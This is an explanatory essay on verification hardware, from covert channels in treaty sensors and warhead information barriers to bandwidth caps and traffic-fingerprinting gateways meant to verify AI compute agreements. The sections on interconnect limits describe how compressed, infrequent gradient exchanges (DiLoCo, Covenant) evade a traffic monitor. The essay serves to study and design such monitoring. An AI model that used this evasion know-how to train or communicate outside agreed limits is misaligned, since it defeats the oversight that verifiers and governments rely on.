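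That accomplice could also forge signatures, which would ruin the record as evidence if this became known. Anderson describes a method for the related Digital Signature Algorithm that doesn't require sharing the key. The device and its accomplice agree on which ten bits of the signature will carry the secret, and the device tries random numbers until those bits match it. This takes about a thousand attempts on average, which is trivial for a computer. By 1998, according to Simmons, the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits per signature, up from a couple when he made the discovery.

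In 1983, when the treaty work was still classified, Simmons published the idea as a puzzle called the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their messages go through a warden, who will put them in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted. The prisoners represent the sensor and the government that built it, and the warden represents the host. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) calls the puzzle a ruse to get academics to pay attention to treaty verification.

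### What the host has to demand

After this discovery, a host had to know that each message had only one valid signature, as well as being able to read the message. Basic RSA has this property. In the toy version used earlier, 14 is the only number below 33 whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Where hidden bits are unacceptable, Anderson recommends a fully deterministic scheme such as RSA. For the same reason, the reporting server uses the message number as its nonce instead of choosing one freely.

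A promise that the device will derive its "random" number by a fixed rule isn't enough if the host needs the private key to check it, because the host could then forge signatures. Changing the data on the way out, as an active warden does with network traffic, wouldn't work either, because even rounding off a suspicious reading would invalidate the signature.

Even with a unique signature, the readings themselves could hide information. In Simmons's scheme, the host checks for this by comparing the decrypted message with the message it expects. That works for a missile silo, since the United States knew whether it had put a missile there. It works less well for a seismometer, because the host doesn't know every digit of the ground's motion. A second instrument next to the first would help, but the two would still differ in the last digits, which could hide information.

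Those digits can hold a lot of hidden data. Carr tested a later Sandia station in Wyoming and found that the 16-bit digitiser on its slowest channel performed like a 14-bit one, so roughly the last two bits of every sample were noise. The channel took one sample per second along each of three axes. Replacing this noise with encrypted text would have hidden about 518,000 bits a day without making the measurements noticeably worse. Carr considered that channel redundant, so the parties could drop it, but the faster channels probably had some noise in their last digits too. Anderson and Petitcolas discuss a similar method that hides an encrypted message at a very low rate in the noise of a video signal. They expected it to be undetectable but had no proof.

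How much this matters depends on what information the station could collect. An ordinary seismometer in a concrete-filled hole, with no incoming commands, can reveal little beyond the ground motion it is supposed to report. The silo sensors were more dangerous because a sensor could give away a missile's position just by identifying itself. For the seismic stations, the main concern is that the builder may have added another sensor or a hidden function, and examining the messages cannot rule that out.

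The host therefore also has to inspect the hardware. Anderson mentions proposals in which one party builds several devices and the other dismantles a sample. If one of ten devices contains a hidden microphone and the host dismantles five, the chance of finding it is one half. If all ten contain one, dismantling a single device is enough, provided the inspectors can recognise the microphone.

### From prototypes to a monitoring network

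Sandia built much of this equipment. It fielded the National Seismic Station, the unattended sensor of the late 1970s, in less than 18 months. A test network followed, with stations in New York, South Dakota, Ontario and on the Cumberland Plateau. The Wyoming station that Carr studied had operated since May 1990 and was still the only one of its type at the time of the 1993 evaluation. The most likely destination for the design was the former Soviet Union. Electronics down the borehole digitised and authenticated the data before sending them to the surface. A satellite link then carried them to a receiving station, which checked that they were genuine. The station ran on propane. There was no money to test the complete system under working conditions, so Carr had to estimate its reliability from the earlier network. This gap was important because a station's host might stage a breakdown.

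Sandia also built a public-key module for treaty equipment. *Public-key Data Authentication for Treaty Verification*, by Draelos and Goldsmith, describes the module, which used the US government's Digital Signature Standard. At the time, the standard used the same algorithm that Anderson uses to show how a signature can hide ten bits. The standard protected verifiers well against forgery, but a host who suspected the module's builder would have had to inspect how the module chose its random numbers.

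The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has many parties instead of two, so shared secret keys are much less suitable, because every state that could check the data could also forge them. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), another Sandia paper, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. The treaty's International Monitoring System monitors the ground, oceans and air for vibrations from explosions, and samples the air for radioactive particles. By 2013 it had sensors at 280 of its 321 planned sites in 89 countries, according to Corden.

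By 1999, stations had to authenticate their data to be certified for the network. Seismic stations and stations that detect low-frequency sound had already demonstrated this. In *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999), a Sandia team demonstrated it on equipment that measures radioactive particles. The equipment signed its messages, and a data centre received and verified them. Signing also became available in commercial instruments. In *Evaluation of the Geotech SMART24BH 20Vpp/5Vpp data acquisition system* (2009), Hart and Rembold tested a borehole recorder that signed its data with a cryptographic card.

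The 1999 demonstration also sent authenticated commands to the station, including one to replace its keys. That command makes it possible to replace a leaked key without sending a technician to a remote site. But it abandons the earlier rule that a station should take no commands, so a host who wants to know what the station can do must now examine every command it accepts.

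## Warhead-measuring devices that both sides can inspect

The host of a seismic station can let everyone read its data because the motion of the ground is not secret, but a nuclear warhead is harder to check. If two states agree to dismantle warheads, the inspector will want evidence that each object is a real weapon and not a dummy. The plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside emits gamma rays and neutrons that could provide this evidence, but a full record of the radiation would also help the inspector work out the weapon's design.

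Since the early 1990s, laboratories have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a device that measures the object, analyses the data internally and shows only a pass or a fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes what each side needs from the device. The host, who owns the warhead, needs to know that it can't leak the data, even if it breaks down. The inspector needs to know that the result comes from a real measurement and that the host has no hidden switch to force a pass. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's authentication. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) compare an ideal barrier to a trusted third party, like an escrow agent acting for both sides.

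Whichever side builds the measuring device, the other has reason to distrust it. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser says that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light". The Lifeboat Foundation relays his story of Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s and were shown only a detector's green light as proof that some weapon components were real. One of them said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. If the inspector brings the machine instead, the host will suspect it of recording what it measures. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron therefore treat checking that the device works as claimed and checking that it protects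 the host's secrets as a single problem, since the system is useful only if both parties trust it.

The two sides also have to agree on what counts as passing. In the attribute approach, the device checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. In the template approach, it compares the object's radiation with a record from a reference warhead, which the parties might pick at random from deployed weapons. Templates work with simpler detectors and take minutes instead of hours, according to Kütt and Glaser. However, the device has to store the template, which is secret. Glaser gives an example of only 12 numbers, measured from a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium in 2017. A warhead's owner would typically consider even that much data about it highly sensitive.

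Most of the early projects aimed for simplicity, but few achieved it. For a joint programme with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, US researchers built a system that used five computers to check six attributes. Its successor had a simple 8-bit controller in the barrier but took its measurements with a computer running Windows XP. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) notes that complex components are harder for an inspector to authenticate, and that processors are likely to be the most complex components.

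### The UK–Norway device

The United Kingdom and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. It was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had tried to collaborate in this field. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the British could not give the Norwegians any information that would help them build a weapon, so the engineers had to design the device without using any such information.

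*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes the resulting device, a light, battery-powered box made of standard commercial parts and connected to a gamma-ray detector. It checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in an object exceeds an agreed threshold. Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239. A host may consider the exact ratio secret but be willing to confirm that it is above the threshold.

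The team wrote the software twice to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version is in Ada, a language that is fairly easy to read, but a program called a compiler has to translate it into the binary code that the device runs, so an inspector who relies on the Ada text also has to trust the compiler. The other is in assembly language, which is much closer to the binary code but more laborious to read. The team also published the software and the circuit diagrams.

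An early prototype looked for cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material. In autumn 2012, the team tested the plutonium version at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples of a few hundred grams with various isotope ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, attended. The team then made the analysis more accurate and in 2014 tested it on internationally recognised standard samples to estimate how often it would wrongly pass or fail an object in a laboratory. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues later tried the method on used reactor fuel (*Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, 2021).

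The two governments call the device a research tool and say that several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection. In the tests, the team knew what was in each sample, but an inspector would have to interpret a green light for an unknown object in the host's own container and building.

In a December 2010 exercise, Norwegians played the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site, which represented a fictional country called Torland. For security reasons, the hosts would not describe how the weapon container was made or hand over plans of the building, so the inspectors could not judge how well the seals or the detector would work, or whether the hosts could fool the measurement. They left without a suitable inspection strategy. Even a perfect information barrier would not have solved this problem. In a separate US–UK exercise in 2010 and 2011, participants' confidence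 "could be easily disrupted", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

### A detector with a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics so simple that both sides could understand all of them. Their detector runs on an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors. Processors today have billions. It uses the template approach and works in four steps:

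1. A gamma ray hits a crystal of sodium iodide and produces a flash of light. The detector turns the flash into a voltage pulse, and an added circuit board converts the height of the pulse into a number from 0 to 255.
2. The 6502 counts how many pulses it receives at each height and stops at 262,144. A typical inspection would produce about 2,000 pulses per second, so this takes a little over two minutes.
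3. The program corrects the scale using gamma rays of a known energy from pieces of thorium welding rod around the crystal.
4. It merges the 256 counts into 12 broad bins and compares them with the template.

The comparison uses a standard statistical test:

χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*

Here *Mᵢ* is the measured count in bin *i*, *Tᵢ* is the template's count, and the sum covers all 12 bins. Suppose the template has 10,000 counts in one bin and the device measures 10,300. That bin adds 300² / 10,000 = 9 to the total. Because radioactive decay is random, two measurements of the same object also differ, but usually by only about 100 counts in a bin of this size. That difference adds about 1, so twelve bins with only this noise would give a total of around 12. Kütt and Glaser set the limit for a pass at 100, but this figure is arbitrary, and the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate the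 actual limit.

For their test, they used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine warhead and the same source with a weak caesium-137 source added as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the scores clearly separated the two. The test shows that a very old computer can do the calculation, and the device performed essentially the same as a modern system with the same kind of detector. The test doesn't show how the device would perform on real weapons. These may vary with age and manufacture, so a limit loose enough to pass all the genuine ones might also pass a good fake.

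The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory. An engineer could read all of it, and it leaves very little room for hidden functions. Kütt and Glaser also argue that nobody in the 1970s could plausibly have sabotaged a processor to defeat a device that nobody had designed yet. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors, so there may be no processor that outsiders understand better.

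The argument from age works only if the chip really is old. A manufacturer still makes the 6502, and a state could put a new chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser therefore plan to look for ways to confirm a chip's age, or to compare its circuit with the known design under an X-ray microscope. The added circuit boards contain newer parts, including a ready-made power supply module, although the designers say they could replace the module with separate components. The prototype can also save its measurements to a floppy disk, which was useful for collecting test data, but a host would have to insist on removing this feature.

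### Building ten and taking three apart

Joint design and simple parts help both sides understand what a device should do, but the sides still need to know that each unit matches the design. As with the treaty sensors, they can check this by dismantling a random sample, provided the builder can't predict which units they will choose.

Suppose the builder has altered one unit out of ten and the other side dismantles three. The chance that the altered unit is among the three is 30%. The parties then choose one of the remaining seven at random for the inspection. The builder gains only if this is the altered unit, and the overall chance of that is 10%. In the other 60% of cases, the altered unit stays in storage.

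If the builder alters *k* of the ten, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − C(10 − *k*, 3) / C(10, 3), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* objects from *a*.

| Altered units out of 10 | Chance that dismantling 3 finds one | Chance that none is found and an altered unit goes into use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 6.0% |

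The builder has the best chance of success, 13.3%, when it alters two units, but it is then four times as likely to get caught. A covert adversary would probably not accept those odds. They apply only if the parties build ten units and use one. If the parties instead use all seven units that remain, a single altered unit has a 70% chance of being among them.

Sampling is even weaker when only one chip in thousands is altered, for the same reason that it misses rare false records. Harack and colleagues conclude that random inspection can work well if a cheater has to modify many devices, but not if modifying one is enough. Their example is a single altered chip that gives an outsider access to the unencrypted data of a whole group of chips.

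If whoever dismantles an altered unit would miss the alteration half the time, the 30% falls to 15%.

The inspector would ideally take apart the unit that measured the warhead, but its memory might still contain traces of the secret. Kütt and Glaser see this as the central conflict, because the inspector may need access to the equipment after the measurement, while the host must be willing to let it measure a secret object. No system has yet met both requirements. In practice, the parties would have to dismantle other units and then make sure nobody swaps or modifies the one in use.

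Seals can help reveal whether someone has opened the equipment. Harack and colleagues mention a cheap way to identify a chip by sticking glitter to it and photographing the pattern. The same method could seal a lid, since anyone who opened it would have to recreate the random position of every flake to avoid detection. But they warn that it is very difficult to make a seal that can withstand a state with plenty of time and money. Cameras and acoustic sensors can also monitor the equipment, but their recordings may create new security risks.

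Each side could also put its own lock on the storeroom, so that neither could enter alone. Norway and the United Kingdom found that the equipment needs protection at every stage from delivery to retrieval. They say that authenticating a device to both sides' satisfaction and then keeping it under control is elaborate and time-consuming.

Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, propose a check that doesn't require opening the device. The inspector gives the device a series of varied inputs while it is in a trusted state and records the outputs. Later, the inspector repeats the series and compares the results, allowing for the random variation in radiation measurements. In a demonstration with a sodium-iodide detector, the method caught two types of tampering, according to the paper's 2024 preprint. This kind of test can examine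 the detector, electronics and software together, but it could miss a hidden switch that responds only to a signal the inspector never tries.

### Which chips anyone can inspect

An inspector with a microscope can compare a 6502 processor with its published circuit. Doing the same for a leading-edge chip would destroy it, because a laboratory would have to photograph each layer with a scanning microscope, then remove that layer to expose the next. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether even this is feasible.

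*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers scanning a random sample of chips in this way. Scanning may be too slow to catch sabotage in time, because modern chips have up to 100 layers and features measured in nanometres. If the chip's designer is untrusted, it also isn't enough to show that a chip matches its design, because the design may contain a backdoor.

X-rays may eventually let inspectors look inside a chip without destroying it. Puschner and colleagues, quoted in the forum discussion *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, think such methods could potentially scan all of a chip's metal layers and consider them more promising than removing the layers one by one. The work is at an early stage. Even a perfect picture of the wiring could miss some sabotage, because researchers have altered a chip's behaviour by changing only the chemical treatment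 of its existing transistors, which leaves the layout unchanged. An X-ray check of a newly made 6502 would have the same problem, which is a good reason to prefer chips of proven age.

The alternative is for both sides to watch the chip being made. Harack and colleagues doubt that this is politically feasible for the most advanced chips, because companies such as TSMC and Nvidia depend on trade secrets that observers could learn. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford survey, examines how an attacker could interfere at each stage from design to manufacture. It concludes that no single countermeasure provides enough protection and recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose sabotage would do the most damage. Neutral third parties could carry out the verification, and manufacturers could share data in ways that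 protect their secrets.

The chip in a monitor would belong in the strictest category, even if it were cheap, because one altered monitor could hide breaches by every computer it monitors. But it could also be one of the easiest chips to inspect. The suggestion to use neutral authorities is less helpful between rivals, who would first have to agree on one they both trust.

### What thirty years of warhead research suggest

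According to Kütt and Glaser, three decades of research had not produced a viable information barrier by 2019. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) describes two groups of experts, funded by the US government to work on the problem, that began meeting in 1999 and 2000. Sceptics conclude that rival states are unlikely ever to trust the same processor. If nuclear laboratories could not agree on a device whose calculations could run on an Apple IIe, the prospects for a jointly trusted AI chip look poor. Some recent designs for AI data centres therefore do not need a jointly trusted processor.

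This record is strong evidence against complex shared devices, but weaker evidence against simple ones. Most of the earlier devices were complicated, and no treaty required anyone to finish and approve one. Kütt and Glaser hope to have a device ready for the next opportunity to make deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. But the UK–Norway device was fairly simple too, and it remained a research tool. Many of its difficulties came from the host's building, the container and the unknown object inside.

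A monitor for a fixed message pattern avoids several of these difficulties. Its rule is public, so it stores no secret template. It reads exact bytes instead of noisy radiation, so either side can send test messages to a duplicate and predict the correct output exactly. The operator does not need to hide from the verifier how the cable and casing are made. However, a monitor that encrypts its readings holds a secret key, which both sides would have to protect much as they would a warhead template.

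The reporting server described earlier sends 1,024 bytes a minute. A 6502 running at its usual speed of one million cycles per second would have about 58,000 cycles for each byte, and comparing a byte with a stored value takes only a few. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a fast processor that both sides trust may be difficult to design and has little precedent, but similarly notes that a separate processor used only for governance can be much slower than the AI chip. It estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years, compared with two to five for making new chips with stronger security.

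This reply is convincing for a server that sends 17 bytes a second. But a single 400-gigabit link in a data centre can carry about three billion times as much, and a chip from 1975 can't read all of that traffic.

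## Limits on how much data AI chips may exchange

A cap on traffic is the easiest restriction to monitor, because counting data is much easier than reading them. The operator divides its AI chips into groups called pods and declares that no pod will send or receive more than a set amount of data per second. Chips within a pod can communicate at any speed. The verifier measures the volume of data crossing the pod's edge without looking at the content. The aim is to show that the pods are serving an existing AI model to users (inference) and not training a large new one together.

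A language model consists of numbers called parameters, or weights, and it reads and writes text in fragments called tokens. To serve many users, an operator loads a copy of the model onto each pod. Each copy takes in and puts out tokens without exchanging data with the other copies. Training also uses many copies, each working on different text, but at every step each copy computes a gradient, which is a proposed correction to every parameter. The copies must average their gradients before the next step. Each training step therefore moves about as much data as the whole model contains, while serving moves only text.

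### The arithmetic

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each pod has a link of 1 gigabit per second. At two bytes per parameter, a gradient is 16 trillion bits, which takes 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours, to send. A training run of 100,000 steps would last 51 years if each pod sent a gradient at every step. Serving the model needs far less bandwidth. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 17 bits are enough to identify any token, so a pod that produces a million tokens a second needs only 17 megabits per second, less than 2% of the link.

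This example assumes that the whole model fits in one pod. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks could serve a trillion-parameter model, and assumes 8,000 racks for training one. But the chips serving a model also exchange a lot of data, especially while the model reads a user's prompt. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), that stage can require fast links between chips in different racks. If the parties make the pod too small, they will slow down legitimate serving.

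A large pod has the opposite problem, because it can train a model without sending anything out. At 40% of their peak speed, 128 Nvidia H100 chips would take about seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would allow for any training run. A cap on traffic between pods can therefore help rule out only runs much bigger than a single pod could manage.

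The operator also has to load the model, which takes as long as sending one gradient and is therefore slow under a tight cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, on pods of 128 H100s. Ordinary training would need 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, while serving would need about 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less. The report assumes that developers could cut the training traffic 10,000-fold with more economical methods, and suggests a cap about 100 times below that reduced rate, at 1 megabit per second. Loading Llama 3.1 under that cap would take 75 days.

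The suggested remedy is a switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could misuse that window to exchange gradients, but loading a model only requires incoming data, so the switch could keep outgoing data slow.

### RAND's fixed set

The idea of limiting how much data AI chips may exchange began in export control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad and invited comments. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the agency's request for technical solutions in *FLI Response to BIS*. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), one proposal from this consultation would have chips communicate at less than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside an authorised pod.

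In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed this into the "fixed set". Each chip would exchange data at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips, so a buyer could not combine many small purchases into a supercomputer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) added a looser version, with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on their total bandwidth. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* listed fixed sets among features the US could require in exported chips.

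Nobody has yet built a chip with such a limit. Ansari rates the chip-level version "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility ratings, but considers limits in the surrounding infrastructure achievable in the near term. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts modest benefits at first and calls the long-term usefulness of fixed sets "increasingly questionable", because training methods need less and less communication. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* places the limit in the network equipment instead of the chip. That version works with chips already in use, but inspectors need access to the building.

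### Tests on four chips

Until 2026, the case for such limits rested mostly on calculations. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tried a prototype under the supervision of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team. In their procedure, the verifier proposes a limit, by default 1 to 10 megabits per second, and the operator can negotiate a higher one by showing that its service needs it. The operator then installs the verifier's monitoring program on every machine. The operator attests that the program covers all the links and that nobody has altered its readings, and the verifier checks the reports.

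In one experiment, researchers used a 100-gigabit link to join two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training two small models produced an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the machines, while answering text queries produced about 10 kilobytes per second. The researchers had worried that traffic from generating images and video might look like training. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, close to their limit of 1 megabyte but far below training. Video produced less traffic because each clip took so long to compute.

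They also tried to evade the monitor with DiLoCo, a method from researchers at Google DeepMind. Each copy of the model trains alone for many steps, and then the copies average their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But the exchanges still caused spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alarm.

This evasion was easy to catch because the program did not try to compress its data or spread them out. The monitor was software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so short bursts could go undetected between readings until their total exceeded a separate limit of 2 gigabytes an hour. A hard cap on the link would not have this weakness.

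Their estimate for a full-sized service also leaves less room than the tests suggest. A 72-chip pod serving DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, might handle 10,000 tokens per second on each chip. At two bytes per token, the whole pod would need 1.4 megabytes per second, or 11.5 megabits, slightly above the top of their default range.

### Training with very little communication

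A cap is useful as evidence only if large-scale training needs much more traffic than serving models does. Developers who want to train across ordinary internet connections are working to reduce the traffic that training needs.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters this way. Each participant had at least eight chips and trained for 30 steps between exchanges. It then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 corrections, each rounded to 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. Each exchange therefore used 0.22 bits per parameter, about 73 times less than a two-byte gradient. The participant saved the unsent corrections and added them to the next round.

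In the trillion-parameter example, these savings reduce the sending time from 16,000 seconds per step to about 7. A cap of 1 gigabit per second would then hardly slow the run. The Covenant model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, but did somewhat worse on several other tests. Meta trained Llama 2 70B in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, however, and the Covenant run used only about an eightieth of the computation used for Llama 3.1 405B.

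The table applies the same savings to DeepSeek-R1, assuming a training step takes ten seconds. It counts only the data each pod sends. Under Covenant's scheme, a pod receives more than it sends because it downloads the other participants' updates.

| Activity | Data sent per second | Compared with serving |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 134 gigabytes | 93,000 times |
| Covenant's compression, exchange every 30 steps | 61 megabytes | 43 times |
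| Covenant's compression, exchange every 500 steps | 3.7 megabytes | 2.5 times |
| Serving on 72 chips | 1.4 megabytes | 1 |

Nobody has shown that the method in the third row works for a model this large. DiLoCo's original test with 500 steps between exchanges used a model of only 150 million parameters, and in a later test, a model with 1.1 billion parameters did worse at 500 steps than at 125. If the method did work, a cap just high enough for serving would make training only 2.5 times slower, which would not deter a determined state.

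The same compression might also have defeated the 2026 prototype, because it would have reduced the DiLoCo test's 100 gigabytes to roughly 1.4. Spread evenly over about 80 minutes, the length of the ordinary run, that is 0.3 megabytes per second, which is below the alarm threshold. However, production pods compute much faster than two A100s, so they would have to exchange data more often to keep their chips busy.

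Other results support this. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) considers a model of 5 billion parameters split between two data centres, with training steps of one second. Keeping the chips busy 90% of the time requires 183 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 0.75 with the most compressed version of the new method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In *SPICE* (November 2026), Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues had each copy of the model send a small share of its parameters to a few changing partners instead of to every other copy. Training kept most of its speed when links temporarily slowed, but the main comparison used a model of only 134 million parameters.

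Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who hides chips at many small sites, each with the computing power of at most 16 H100s. The cheapest hardware for a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost $13 million with connections of 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. Rahman still considers bandwidth caps a poor defence, because the developer can buy a faster connection and there are too many broadband customers to audit. A registry of chips would work better, since scattered training wastes computation and therefore needs more chips.

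This objection applies to hidden sites. At a declared data centre, the verifier can control the link, and Rahman's figures suggest that a tight enough cap would make cheating very expensive, since lowering it from 30 to 10 megabits multiplies the price by more than 20. The suggested cap of 1 megabit is ten times tighter than that. These figures are uncertain, though, because Rahman based the efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The declared pods would also be several times larger than the hidden sites.

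A cheater could instead divide the model's layers among the pods, which would then exchange intermediate results rather than gradients. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that a 1-megabit link would carry results for only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, while Llama's training processed 2.6 million per second. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), chips stayed busy over 97% of the time with such results compressed, but the links were at least 100 times faster than this cap and the model had 512 million parameters.

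A tight cap provides the least assurance against training that consists mostly of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so pods can do most of the computation while exchanging little but text. Pods could also write training material for a later model. The developer would still have to send updated weights to the pods, but a method called LoRA reduces the amount to send by changing only a small fraction of them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether caps would prevent these kinds of training. Low traffic is therefore good evidence against ordinary large-scale training, but by itself it doesn't rule out all training.

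### Wires, firmware and counters

The parties could enforce a cap on the data exchanged between chips with slow wiring, the chips' firmware (built-in control software), or a separate device that counts traffic. Each method poses a different risk to the operator.

Slow wiring is the easiest option to understand, but it is hard for the verifier to make sure that there is no other connection. A hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone might be enough for distributed training, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks radio signals. It also calls for cameras and surprise inspections. Because a plain cable can't record anything, the operator's main worry is what the inspectors and cameras might learn about the site. The operator can restore the fast cables if the agreement collapses, which makes the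 agreement less risky to sign but also easier to break.

If the limit were set in firmware, the verifier might not need to visit. Nvidia's H100 already counts the data it exchanges with other chips. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined cheater, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. A stronger version would need a secure processor on or beside the chip.

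This option is the most dangerous for the operator, because the operator can't fully inspect such a chip and whoever authorises the pods could refuse to authorise a replacement. Rahman cites Meta's rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, which would mean a failure about every 16 days in a pod of 128. Ansari warns that many states would also reject any power to disable chips remotely, because it would give the holder political leverage. The same concern has come up in the US, where a draft chip-security bill would prohibit features that disable a chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

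A separate device can count traffic without any changes to the chips. Amodo has built a prototype that uses programmable network cards to limit traffic to each tray of chips. Such a device could copy the operator's traffic or cut off the service. Encrypting the traffic before it reaches the device protects the content, but the count still reveals how busy the service is. Some operators may want a limiter anyway because it also slows model theft. Anthropic already limits outgoing data for that purpose.

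The packet counter can be very simple. At 1 megabit per second, a link carries about 83 full-sized packets a second, which even the warhead detector's 6502 processor could count. But if the packets are encrypted, the verifier can't use the count to tell a customer's answer from a compressed gradient of the same length.

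## A gateway that rewrites and fingerprints all data centre traffic

A traffic count would be more useful to the verifier if the contents of some packets could be checked later. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that hashes all the data entering or leaving a data centre and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. The verifier can later pick any hash, and the operator must then supply the matching data to a separate facility, which checks whether declared work produced them without showing them to the verifier. If someone had hidden a compressed gradient among customers' answers, the operator would have no declared work to explain that hash.

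The gateway, called the Secure Gateway Device, sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through those cables, but it can't stop the operator from doing such work inside the building. The design assumes that physical monitoring leaves no other way out for the data.

The gateway rewrites each packet's headers and controls its timing, in addition to hashing its contents, because a sender can also hide information in the headers or timing, just as the reporting server could.

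### Wardens that change the messages

In Simmons's prisoners' problem, the warden reads each message and decides whether to deliver it. An active warden also rewrites every field that the sender could have chosen freely, then sends the result on as a new signal.

An optical fibre might officially carry data only in the brightness of its light, while a dishonest transmitter hides extra data in the light's polarisation or phase. Converting the light to bits and then producing new light from them is enough to remove this hidden data, even if nobody knew to look for it.

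Many header fields in internet traffic can be changed without invalidating a signature, unlike the treaty sensors' signed messages. Home routers already rewrite some of these fields.

Cankaya and colleagues trace the idea of an active warden from Simmons through Anderson and Petitcolas to two working versions. Fisk and colleagues described the first, built in software, in 2003. In 2020, Xing and colleagues at Rice University presented NetWarden, a reprogrammed network switch that removes covert channels from packet headers and timing. It could track 200,000 connections at once and handle links of 100 gigabits per second. In a later working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya reports knowing of no active warden more advanced than NetWarden.

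Both versions assume that one party trusts the warden. That assumption fails between rivals, because whoever controls the new header values can use them to send messages. The new gateway therefore has to prevent the operator from using them to send data out, as it could with the original values, and the verifier from using them to pass on what its equipment has read.

### One packet's route

A customer's question reaches the data centre encrypted. A router at the edge passes it to a machine that removes the transport encryption, which protects data crossing a network. The Secure Gateway Device sits between that machine and the internal network that leads to the AI chips, so it can hash readable text that the operator can easily store. The answer takes the same route in reverse and passes through the gateway before it is encrypted.

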